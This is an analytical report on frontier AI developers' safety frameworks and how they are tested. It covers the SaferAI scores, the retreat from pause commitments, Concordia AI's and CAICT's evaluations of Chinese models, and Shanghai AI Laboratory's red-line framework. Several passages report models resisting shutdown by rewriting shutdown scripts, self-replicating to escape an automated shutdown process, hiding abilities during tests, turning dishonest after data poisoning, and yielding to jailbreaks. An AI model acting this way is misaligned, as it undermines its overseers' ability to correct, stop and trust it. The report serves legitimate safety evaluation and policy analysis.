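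Comparisons within countries also suggest that ownership has little effect. None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, whether or not the table classes it as state-backed. Z.ai has also signed Chinese industry commitments, but those are not its own framework. In Abu Dhabi, G42 and TII both have close ties to the same government, but only G42 has published a framework, so state ownership evidently does not prevent a developer from publishing one.

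Releasing open-weight models does not rule out having a framework either. All of the six signatories without one, except Inflection, are known for open-weight models. But G42 has a framework and publishes its weights, and Meta wrote its first framework when its flagship models were still open-weight. Meta's current version requires the safeguards on an open-weight release to hold up when people train the model further. It is doubtful that any safeguard can meet that standard, but Meta has shown that a framework can at least address the problem.

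Some companies without a framework may believe they no longer build frontier models. Inflection, for example, had lost two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. But Cohere and Magic published frameworks even though their models are not at the frontier. The excuse is even weaker for Z.ai and Mistral, which present themselves as competitors to the leading companies.

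### How strong the frameworks are

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. The simplest way to assess the frameworks is to check each one for what the Seoul text asked for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers 12 frameworks, of which nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

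Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, while Magic and NVIDIA have conditions for halting development but not a release. Cohere has neither. In December 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this measure, only those six had put the central promise from Seoul into writing, and several have since weakened it.

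SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks in much more detail, scoring them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (reducing them with safeguards), and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

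| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
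| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. Scores are this low partly because SaferAI compared a young field with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. To estimate what is achievable now, SaferAI combined the best score that any company received on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

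The room for improvement varies by subject. In governance, a framework combining the companies' best practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors are already common in banking, but most AI companies have not written them into their frameworks. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39%. The methods needed to score higher may not exist yet, because nobody has a reliable way to turn a model's test results into an estimate of harm. No company met some of the criteria. For instance, none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

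G42's third place is only tentative evidence that a state-backed company can write a better framework than Google DeepMind or Microsoft. SaferAI, which rated the frameworks, discloses that it had helped write G42's, so that framework is likely to match its criteria. G42's rank also depends on its governance score. On the average of the other three groups of criteria, G42 scores just under 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which both score about 23%. SaferAI's researchers also point out that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to act on them.

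Naver's framework is weak on nearly every criterion but scores 90% for board-level oversight, because it gives the board or its risk committee the final decision on risks. xAI scores above the median for identifying and analysing risks but gets only 5% for treating them, the lowest score in that group. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap, noting that xAI names safeguards such as filters and safety training without tying them to its thresholds.

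Meta and Google DeepMind are one point apart, which is too little to mean much when the scoring involves judgement. The Institute put them in the opposite order. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for optional wording and credited Meta for describing in detail how a model might contribute to a catastrophe.

SaferAI scored the frameworks as they stood before a series of revisions in 2026. Anthropic replaced its policy in February, and Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April. The ranking may therefore have changed, particularly at the top, where only one point separated Anthropic from OpenAI.

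### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks is much harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answers to the Institute's survey, so it mainly shows what the company is willing to claim about its implementation.

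Companies have acted on a threshold in some documented cases. Anthropic (2026) reports that it switched on stricter protections in May 2025, including filters that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, because its policy required them for more capable models. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5's reasoning model had reached the company's "High" threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then reviewed the evidence on whether the safeguards were sufficient. These cases show that a framework can make a company do extra work before a release, but they do not test the promise to stop, because both companies considered their safeguards adequate.

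xAI provides the clearest evidence of a promise not kept. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also found that Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in the draft framework that xAI had published in February. The final version, which xAI published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI could say that a draft does not bind anyone. Still, a threshold does little good if the company can remove it after building a model that crosses it.

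xAI weakened other wording at the same time. In February it promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately also became optional. These changes make future breaches harder to identify, since a company can hardly break a promise to do something it may or may not do.

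Compliance also depends on who can stop a release. At OpenAI, company leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive has the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and release decisions. Meta leaves approval to its Chief AI Officer. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that reviewed its response plans, but its newer framework refers only to the "appropriate governance function". xAI does not specify who decides.

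SaferAI credits only Anthropic and G42 with a firm commitment to outside reviews of compliance. Anthropic's review, which takes place roughly once a year, covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk assessment on time without judging whether the assessment's conclusion was right. SaferAI concedes that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company is more or less careful than its framework suggests.

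### The retreat from pausing

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy's "if-then" commitments, if a model reached a given level of capability, Anthropic had to introduce matching safeguards, or pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, traces its history. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it needed only to find that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then press the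 US government to regulate. METR's *Published company policies* dates the second version to October 2024, five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments are fairly modest and include keeping existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic now starts from lower standards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started from high standards that it could lower if competitors did not match them.

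Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they often did not. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Yet a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, a company might be unable to build some safeguards alone. RAND, an American research institute, considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

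Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it will grade its own progress. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

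Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They say its overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or explain away. The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and other companies do not report on such models in as structured a way. But they worry that a report will draw less attention than an announced pause would have, and that the public may barely notice if Anthropic reports an unacceptably high risk and releases the model anyway.

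Their argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, but less so if the promise was influencing earlier decisions, for instance by pushing staff to finish safeguards before they were needed. Anthropic says the old policy did this. It hopes public goals will have the same effect, but missing a goal has no fixed consequence. Anthropic has also revised the policy four more times since February, which makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises will last.

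OpenAI had already made its own promises conditional in April 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements in light of the risks from another developer's model. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also explain why its safeguards are more protective.

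Google DeepMind followed with version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which, unlike the previous version, allows the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. The new version also made some thresholds vaguer. One previously gave the example of a model that could double the pace of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024, but now refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considers the company's earlier pause commitments effectively void, although METR still counted version 3.0 among the frameworks with conditions for halting.

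In its earlier framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached the "critical" level and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, which arguably excluded a model if a rival's offered the same help. The April 2026 version broadened the definition to include models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Meta had retreated from its commitment to pause. In the Institute's summary of the new approval process, Meta's officers can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model, but stopping development is not listed as an option.

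All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has defended flexible thresholds. It argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from another company's equally capable model. But each new model gives attackers another system to try, perhaps with different weaknesses, so "small" risks from several companies could add up to a large one.

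Competitor clauses also let the least careful developer influence the others. OpenAI's condition prevents it from falling below a rival's standard, but the rival need not have signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not, and nobody can guarantee the safeguards on an open-weight model once users have their own copies. If such a model crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds first, OpenAI could consider relaxing its own requirements.

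It is hard to say whether the four companies have broken the Seoul commitments. They promised not to develop or release a model whose risks exceed the threshold, with no exception for competition. But companies choose their own thresholds and may base them on any relevant risk factor, which could include what other models can already do. They may also revise their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic clearly did so in 2026, whereas Google DeepMind's explanation seems inadequate. The six signatories with no framework have more clearly broken the commitments, unless they can show that they build no frontier models.

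Anthropic's 2026 revision is unlikely to explain the whole retreat, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their competitor clauses in 2025. The order of events is also evidence against the idea that a developer's legal form protects its safety promises. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, both made their promises conditional on rivals' behaviour before Google DeepMind did. That fits the view that developers cut corners because they fear being overtaken, though both companies also have investors who would lose money during a pause.

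## Concordia AI's evidence on Chinese developers

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published no safety frameworks, so studying Chinese developers' safety practices requires other evidence. Much of what exists in English comes from Concordia AI. Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose. Concordia surveys Chinese policy, research and industry in regular reports and a newsletter, and it also tests models.

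Concordia AI, then called Concordia Consulting, published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report, of about 160 pages, in October 2023, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026, according to the organisation's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In it, Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* puts the figure for 2023 at only a couple a month. Concordia noted in an earlier report that researchers who design evaluations had once concentrated on toxic or biased output but were paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse.

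Of the 28 key research groups Concordia identified in the 2026 edition, 20 are at universities, so companies, state laboratories and all others account for at most eight. Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored about a tenth of the papers. Most of the 28 groups presumably have no frontier model to release or hold back, so an increase in papers does not mean that companies are testing more. The groups' output is a better guide to how many people in China could test a model for severe risks than to how much testing the developers do.

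In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Moonshot's attempt to limit its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Chinese developers evidently do respond to particular risks. ByteDance's new department is harder to assess until outsiders learn how many people work there and whether they can delay a release.

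### The risk monitoring platform

In late 2025 Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to concentrate on catastrophic risks. It covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia also compares model families such as Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and xAI's Grok. Because Concordia tests the models, even a company that publishes nothing gets a score, whereas the Future of Life Institute grades companies largely on what they disclose.

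The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covers four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which a model acts outside human direction. In each domain Concordia runs existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure what a model can do, such as finding the fault in a laboratory protocol or exploiting a software flaw, and others measure how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses a harmful request or whether it answers honestly. Concordia combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index, which rises with greater capability and falls with better safety.

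Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier" of models with the worst combinations of the two scores. A model belongs to this group unless another model is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model that scores 70 for capability and 50 for safety is excluded if another scores 80 and 40. Most of the models in the group were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

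The highest risk index that any model had reached rose in all four domains during the year before the report.

| Domain | Rise in the highest risk index | Some of the results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and on a set of hacking exercises from 25 to 40 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols; on one benchmark, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
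| Chemical risks | 17% | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slightly; 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

These percentages track the riskiest model in each domain, so a single careless release can raise them even if every other developer improves. Among model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had consistently low risk indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and the Chinese company MiniMax spiked early in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, then declined. Grok's index for loss of control rose sharply, as did Hunyuan's for biological risks. On a separate test of how well safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80.

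Country does not explain this pattern well, since xAI, an American company, had one of the sharpest increases while three Chinese families were improving. Keeping a model closed does not explain it well either, because xAI's Grok is closed. The top of the ranking matches the Future of Life Institute's, with Anthropic and OpenAI first in both. This agreement gives the ranking some support, because the two organisations used different methods and one of them, Concordia AI, is in Beijing.

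Most of the models at the very top of the capability ranking were closed. Across the wider field, Concordia found that open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety scores, except in the biological domain, where open-weight models scored notably lower. An open-weight model may still be more dangerous than a closed model with the same scores, because users can train it to stop refusing requests.

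A weak model with almost no safeguards may get a low risk index because it cannot do much harm, so a low index does not prove that a developer is careful either. The safety score is more useful for judging a developer's conduct, but it still measures the finished product. A company might test a model thoroughly and release it with poor safeguards anyway, or train a cautious model without ever checking it for dangerous abilities.

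In its first-quarter report, published in May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. By August, Concordia was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The risk index can rise even as safeguards improve if abilities grow faster than safeguards, and abilities grew substantially in 2026. But a severalfold rise is so much larger than the 17% to 50% rise in the first report that some of it may come from the new version of the platform. If Concordia changed the benchmarks or how it combines the scores, the two sets of figures measure different things.

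### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

The Future of Life Institute had found no published DeepSeek tests for help with biological or chemical weapons. In November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an outside test that DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for. It covers the platform's four domains and adds harmful manipulation. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

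Concordia concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not independently carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might lower the knowledge needed for some work with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model was much safer than its predecessor. Its refusal to help with persuasion on harmful topics had also improved but was still clearly weaker than the other models'.

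The results depended heavily on guardrails, the extra protections a company can add when it runs a model as a service. Under deliberate attack, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gains in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when it had guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the guardrails off, so the results without them matter at least as much.

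Concordia also tested whether the model would resist being switched off. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia warns against reading too much into such figures because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The model might behave better or worse when it believes the situation is real.

The assessment is good evidence that a Chinese company will submit to outside testing and let the tester publish unwelcome results, but weaker evidence that such testing happens before release. The "0813" in the model's name appears to mean 13 August, more than three months before the assessment came out. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the comparison models, only in late August, so Concordia probably did at least part of the work after DeepSeek's release. Concordia also tested the model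 through DeepSeek's API, so it saw only inputs and outputs. This method cannot measure what a user could do by training the downloaded weights further.

### Promises through the industry alliance

DeepSeek's conduct is also hard to predict from the pledges it signs. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments coordinated by China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. These promises overlap with those made in Seoul but are more general.

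The companies restated the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the new text as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek was not among the signatories, which at the time looked like declining interest in safety. Sixteen months later, DeepSeek had a commissioned assessment, while companies that signed both times had not necessarily done anything comparable.

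In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed a further pledge, the Alliance's commitments on making AI agents safe, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, for instance by operating a computer. Within weeks, an agent called OpenClaw had spread so fast in China that several government agencies issued warnings about it. The Alliance responded by collecting good practices from cloud providers and running its own security tests.

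Companies can easily sign the Alliance's pledges without keeping them, because outsiders would need to see inside a company to know whether its safety team does any real work. Pledges like the one made in Seoul, to publish a framework by a set date, are easier to check because the public can see which companies missed the deadline. The Chinese commitments are therefore weak evidence of what companies do unless someone tests the models.

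### CAICT's tests

The main state-affiliated tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the AI Industry Alliance. In the 2026 round, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results. A good score helps to persuade customers, which is probably one reason companies take part, and those that expect a bad score can choose not to.

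CAICT's most detailed published results come from tests of 15 open-weight coding models in July 2025: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives some of the results behind the ratings. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to get around their safeguards and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

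These tests could have helped a lot with the question of ownership, because they compared a state-backed company, Z.ai, with two private-sector rivals in the same country, using the same tests on models released in the same way. But CAICT leaves the names out of most of its results. The totals support only one conclusion about a particular company, which is that at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, since only four of the 15 models tested rated better than medium. Z.ai's four models could all have been among the safest or all among the most dangerous.

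CAICT's habit of not naming models weakens other findings too. It reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at three times the earlier rate when testers tried to induce it, but did not say which model. CAICT does make exceptions. It named DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology company, which found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Anonymity may well persuade more companies to take part, and regulators may see the names. But it also spares a company with a dangerous model public embarrassment, which the Future of Life Institute relies on to put pressure on companies.

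CAICT has historically paid less attention to the severe risks that Concordia AI tests for. In a November 2025 report, it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

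This began to change in February 2026, when CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark. The new version adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests of agents and of AI in settings such as energy and finance. Concordia AI notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year cover only part of this list. During 2025, the published results had narrowed to hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe task.

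Official interest has kept growing. In July 2026, Chinese authorities started building a state-led safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In September, the country's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI, according to Concordia AI. It is still unclear whether these concerns will lead to tests with published, named results.

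### What the law requires before launch

Even companies that take no part in CAICT's programme must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, before they offer the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required this since August 2023. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process but not their test results. A Chinese chatbot can therefore go through many tests before launch without foreign researchers being able to read the results.

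Much of this testing concerns political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined the standards that took effect in November 2025 and a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to them. The questions test for violations of "core socialist values", including whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Alliance's commitments contributed to the standards. A company can pass such tests even if no one has checked whether its model helps people make a pathogen.

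The law requires much less for severe risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to ChinAI, Zhang says the rules rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

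The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in China, so a developer that only publishes model weights for others to run may not need to file. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track where they spread. Concordia AI reports that they want a permanent centre to set common processes, methods and standards for assessing these risks.

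Outsiders can see very little of the testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes old models, so it probably makes current flagships look worse than they are. It also covers only published results. Given the filing rules, some of the 813 releases with no safety disclosure must have gone through tests that only the company and the regulator saw.

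### Access and independence

A well-connected observer is valuable because companies and regulators withhold so much. Concordia's staff read Chinese policy papers and technical reports in the original, and they notice things that a translated summary would miss, such as CAICT's narrowing results. They are also welcome in both China and the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026 on China's approach to AI safety. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted, and the European Union's AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what should qualify an outside evaluator as independent.

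Concordia's independence is open to question. It wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-run developer whose director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired the AI safety group of China's main standards body since March 2026. A CAICT official is one of the group's vice-chairs. Concordia also holds its annual forum at the World AI Conference, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks in 2025, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes. Concordia would find it much harder to work in Beijing if it lost the goodwill of these institutions.

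Funding creates a similar problem. EconoTimes cites the writer Nick Corvino's argument that China has little philanthropy for independent safety research and that commercial safety providers depend on paying customers. Foreign nonprofits funding work in China must register an office there or go through a Chinese partner. Concordia offers consulting, and the companies whose models need assessing have the most reason to pay for a safety assessment.

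Concordia AI agreed a fee for the DeepSeek assessment in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These sensible terms remove the simplest way to buy a good result, but Concordia AI could still hope for another commission, from DeepSeek or from a rival watching how DeepSeek fares. A company also chooses which model to submit, and it may prefer one it expects to do well.

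Still, Concordia AI has published findings that a captured organisation would have left out. It reported that American model families withstood attacks on their safeguards better than any Chinese family, and that DeepSeek's model tried to avoid being shut down. Any bias is more likely to affect its interpretations. When a Chinese government white paper mentioned the dangers of combining AI with chemistry but not with biology or nuclear technology, Concordia suggested that the government might have wanted to highlight its work with the international chemical weapons watchdog. That may be right, but a less sympathetic observer might have interpreted the omission as a lack of concern.

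Concordia's test results require less trust than its accounts of companies' internal safety work, which outsiders cannot check in the same way. Many of its benchmarks are public, as are the weights of most of the Chinese models it tests, so a laboratory in another country could repeat much of the testing and compare the scores.

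## State-run laboratories and state-backed companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, also trains models and publishes their weights. The AI Safety Index does not cover the laboratory or Abu Dhabi's two main developers, the state-backed G42 and the state-run Technology Innovation Institute (TII). Outsiders therefore have to judge all three largely by what they publish about themselves.

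### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released their framework in July 2025 as an example for other developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The framework's red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and its yellow lines give early warning by marking concrete scenarios that could lead to them. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

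A developer draws a yellow line by working out where people would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. The developer then tests for those abilities. For biology, the framework recommends WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks.

| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
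|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red one | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards are adequate |

The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), co-written by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. The title refers to a graph of capability against safety, on which a model that gains both at the same pace follows a 45-degree line. The paper proposed basic tests for models below the yellow line and stricter ones above it, to complement company policies such as Anthropic's. It also called for scientists to agree on where the lines should go. Until they do, two laboratories could put the same model in different zones.

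The yellow zone poses a problem for open-weight developers, who cannot control how a model is deployed once users have downloaded it. Read strictly, the framework would bar developers from releasing the weights of any yellow-zone model.

### Two risk analyses

In July 2025 the laboratory applied the framework to 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

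| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises and unaided attacks | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, fixing faulty laboratory protocols | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, hiding abilities during tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
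| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone, because the risk does not depend on capability alone |

No model crossed a red line. The result for biology and chemistry is the least reassuring, because the laboratory said it would need more detailed study to reach a firmer conclusion. Safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion also declined gradually in newer models.

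The persuasion result shows that the zones have little force. Most of the models were in the yellow zone, which requires controlled deployment, but 13 of the 18 were open-weight models that anyone could already download. The laboratory also had no authority over the companies that made the models.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the analysis in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They listed 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The update covers five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and, more importantly, biology and chemistry, where the first analysis had been least certain. Its summary table no longer sorts results into zones, and it concludes only that current risks are manageable. That makes it harder to see whether any newer model had moved from green to yellow.

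The new cyber tests added 17 difficult scenarios, and the models had limited success. They quickly solved easy and medium tasks in separate hacking exercises but failed those that required long planning. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. In an experiment on deception, corrupting 1% to 5% of a model's training data made it dishonest about unrelated subjects. Agents that stored memories and built their own tools drifted towards unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection.

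The researchers also tested some remedies. Setting an attacking AI against a defending one raised the success rate for repairing software flaws by over 30%. A training method cut the average shift in a small Qwen model's opinions under persuasion by 62%. These results are useful to any developer, and the work goes beyond what a company needs to do to clear its own model for release.

In the update's self-replication experiment, an agent had to run a service while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The agent succeeded if it set up a separate deployment that the process could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning succeeded in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 20%, though Gemini launched far more copies than it needed.

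These figures are weak evidence that a model would copy itself against its operator's wishes. The instructions told the agent that it must keep the service available, so copying itself was a way of doing its job. The experiment used the models from the 2025 analysis, so it provides no evidence about GPT-5.2 or the other newer models.

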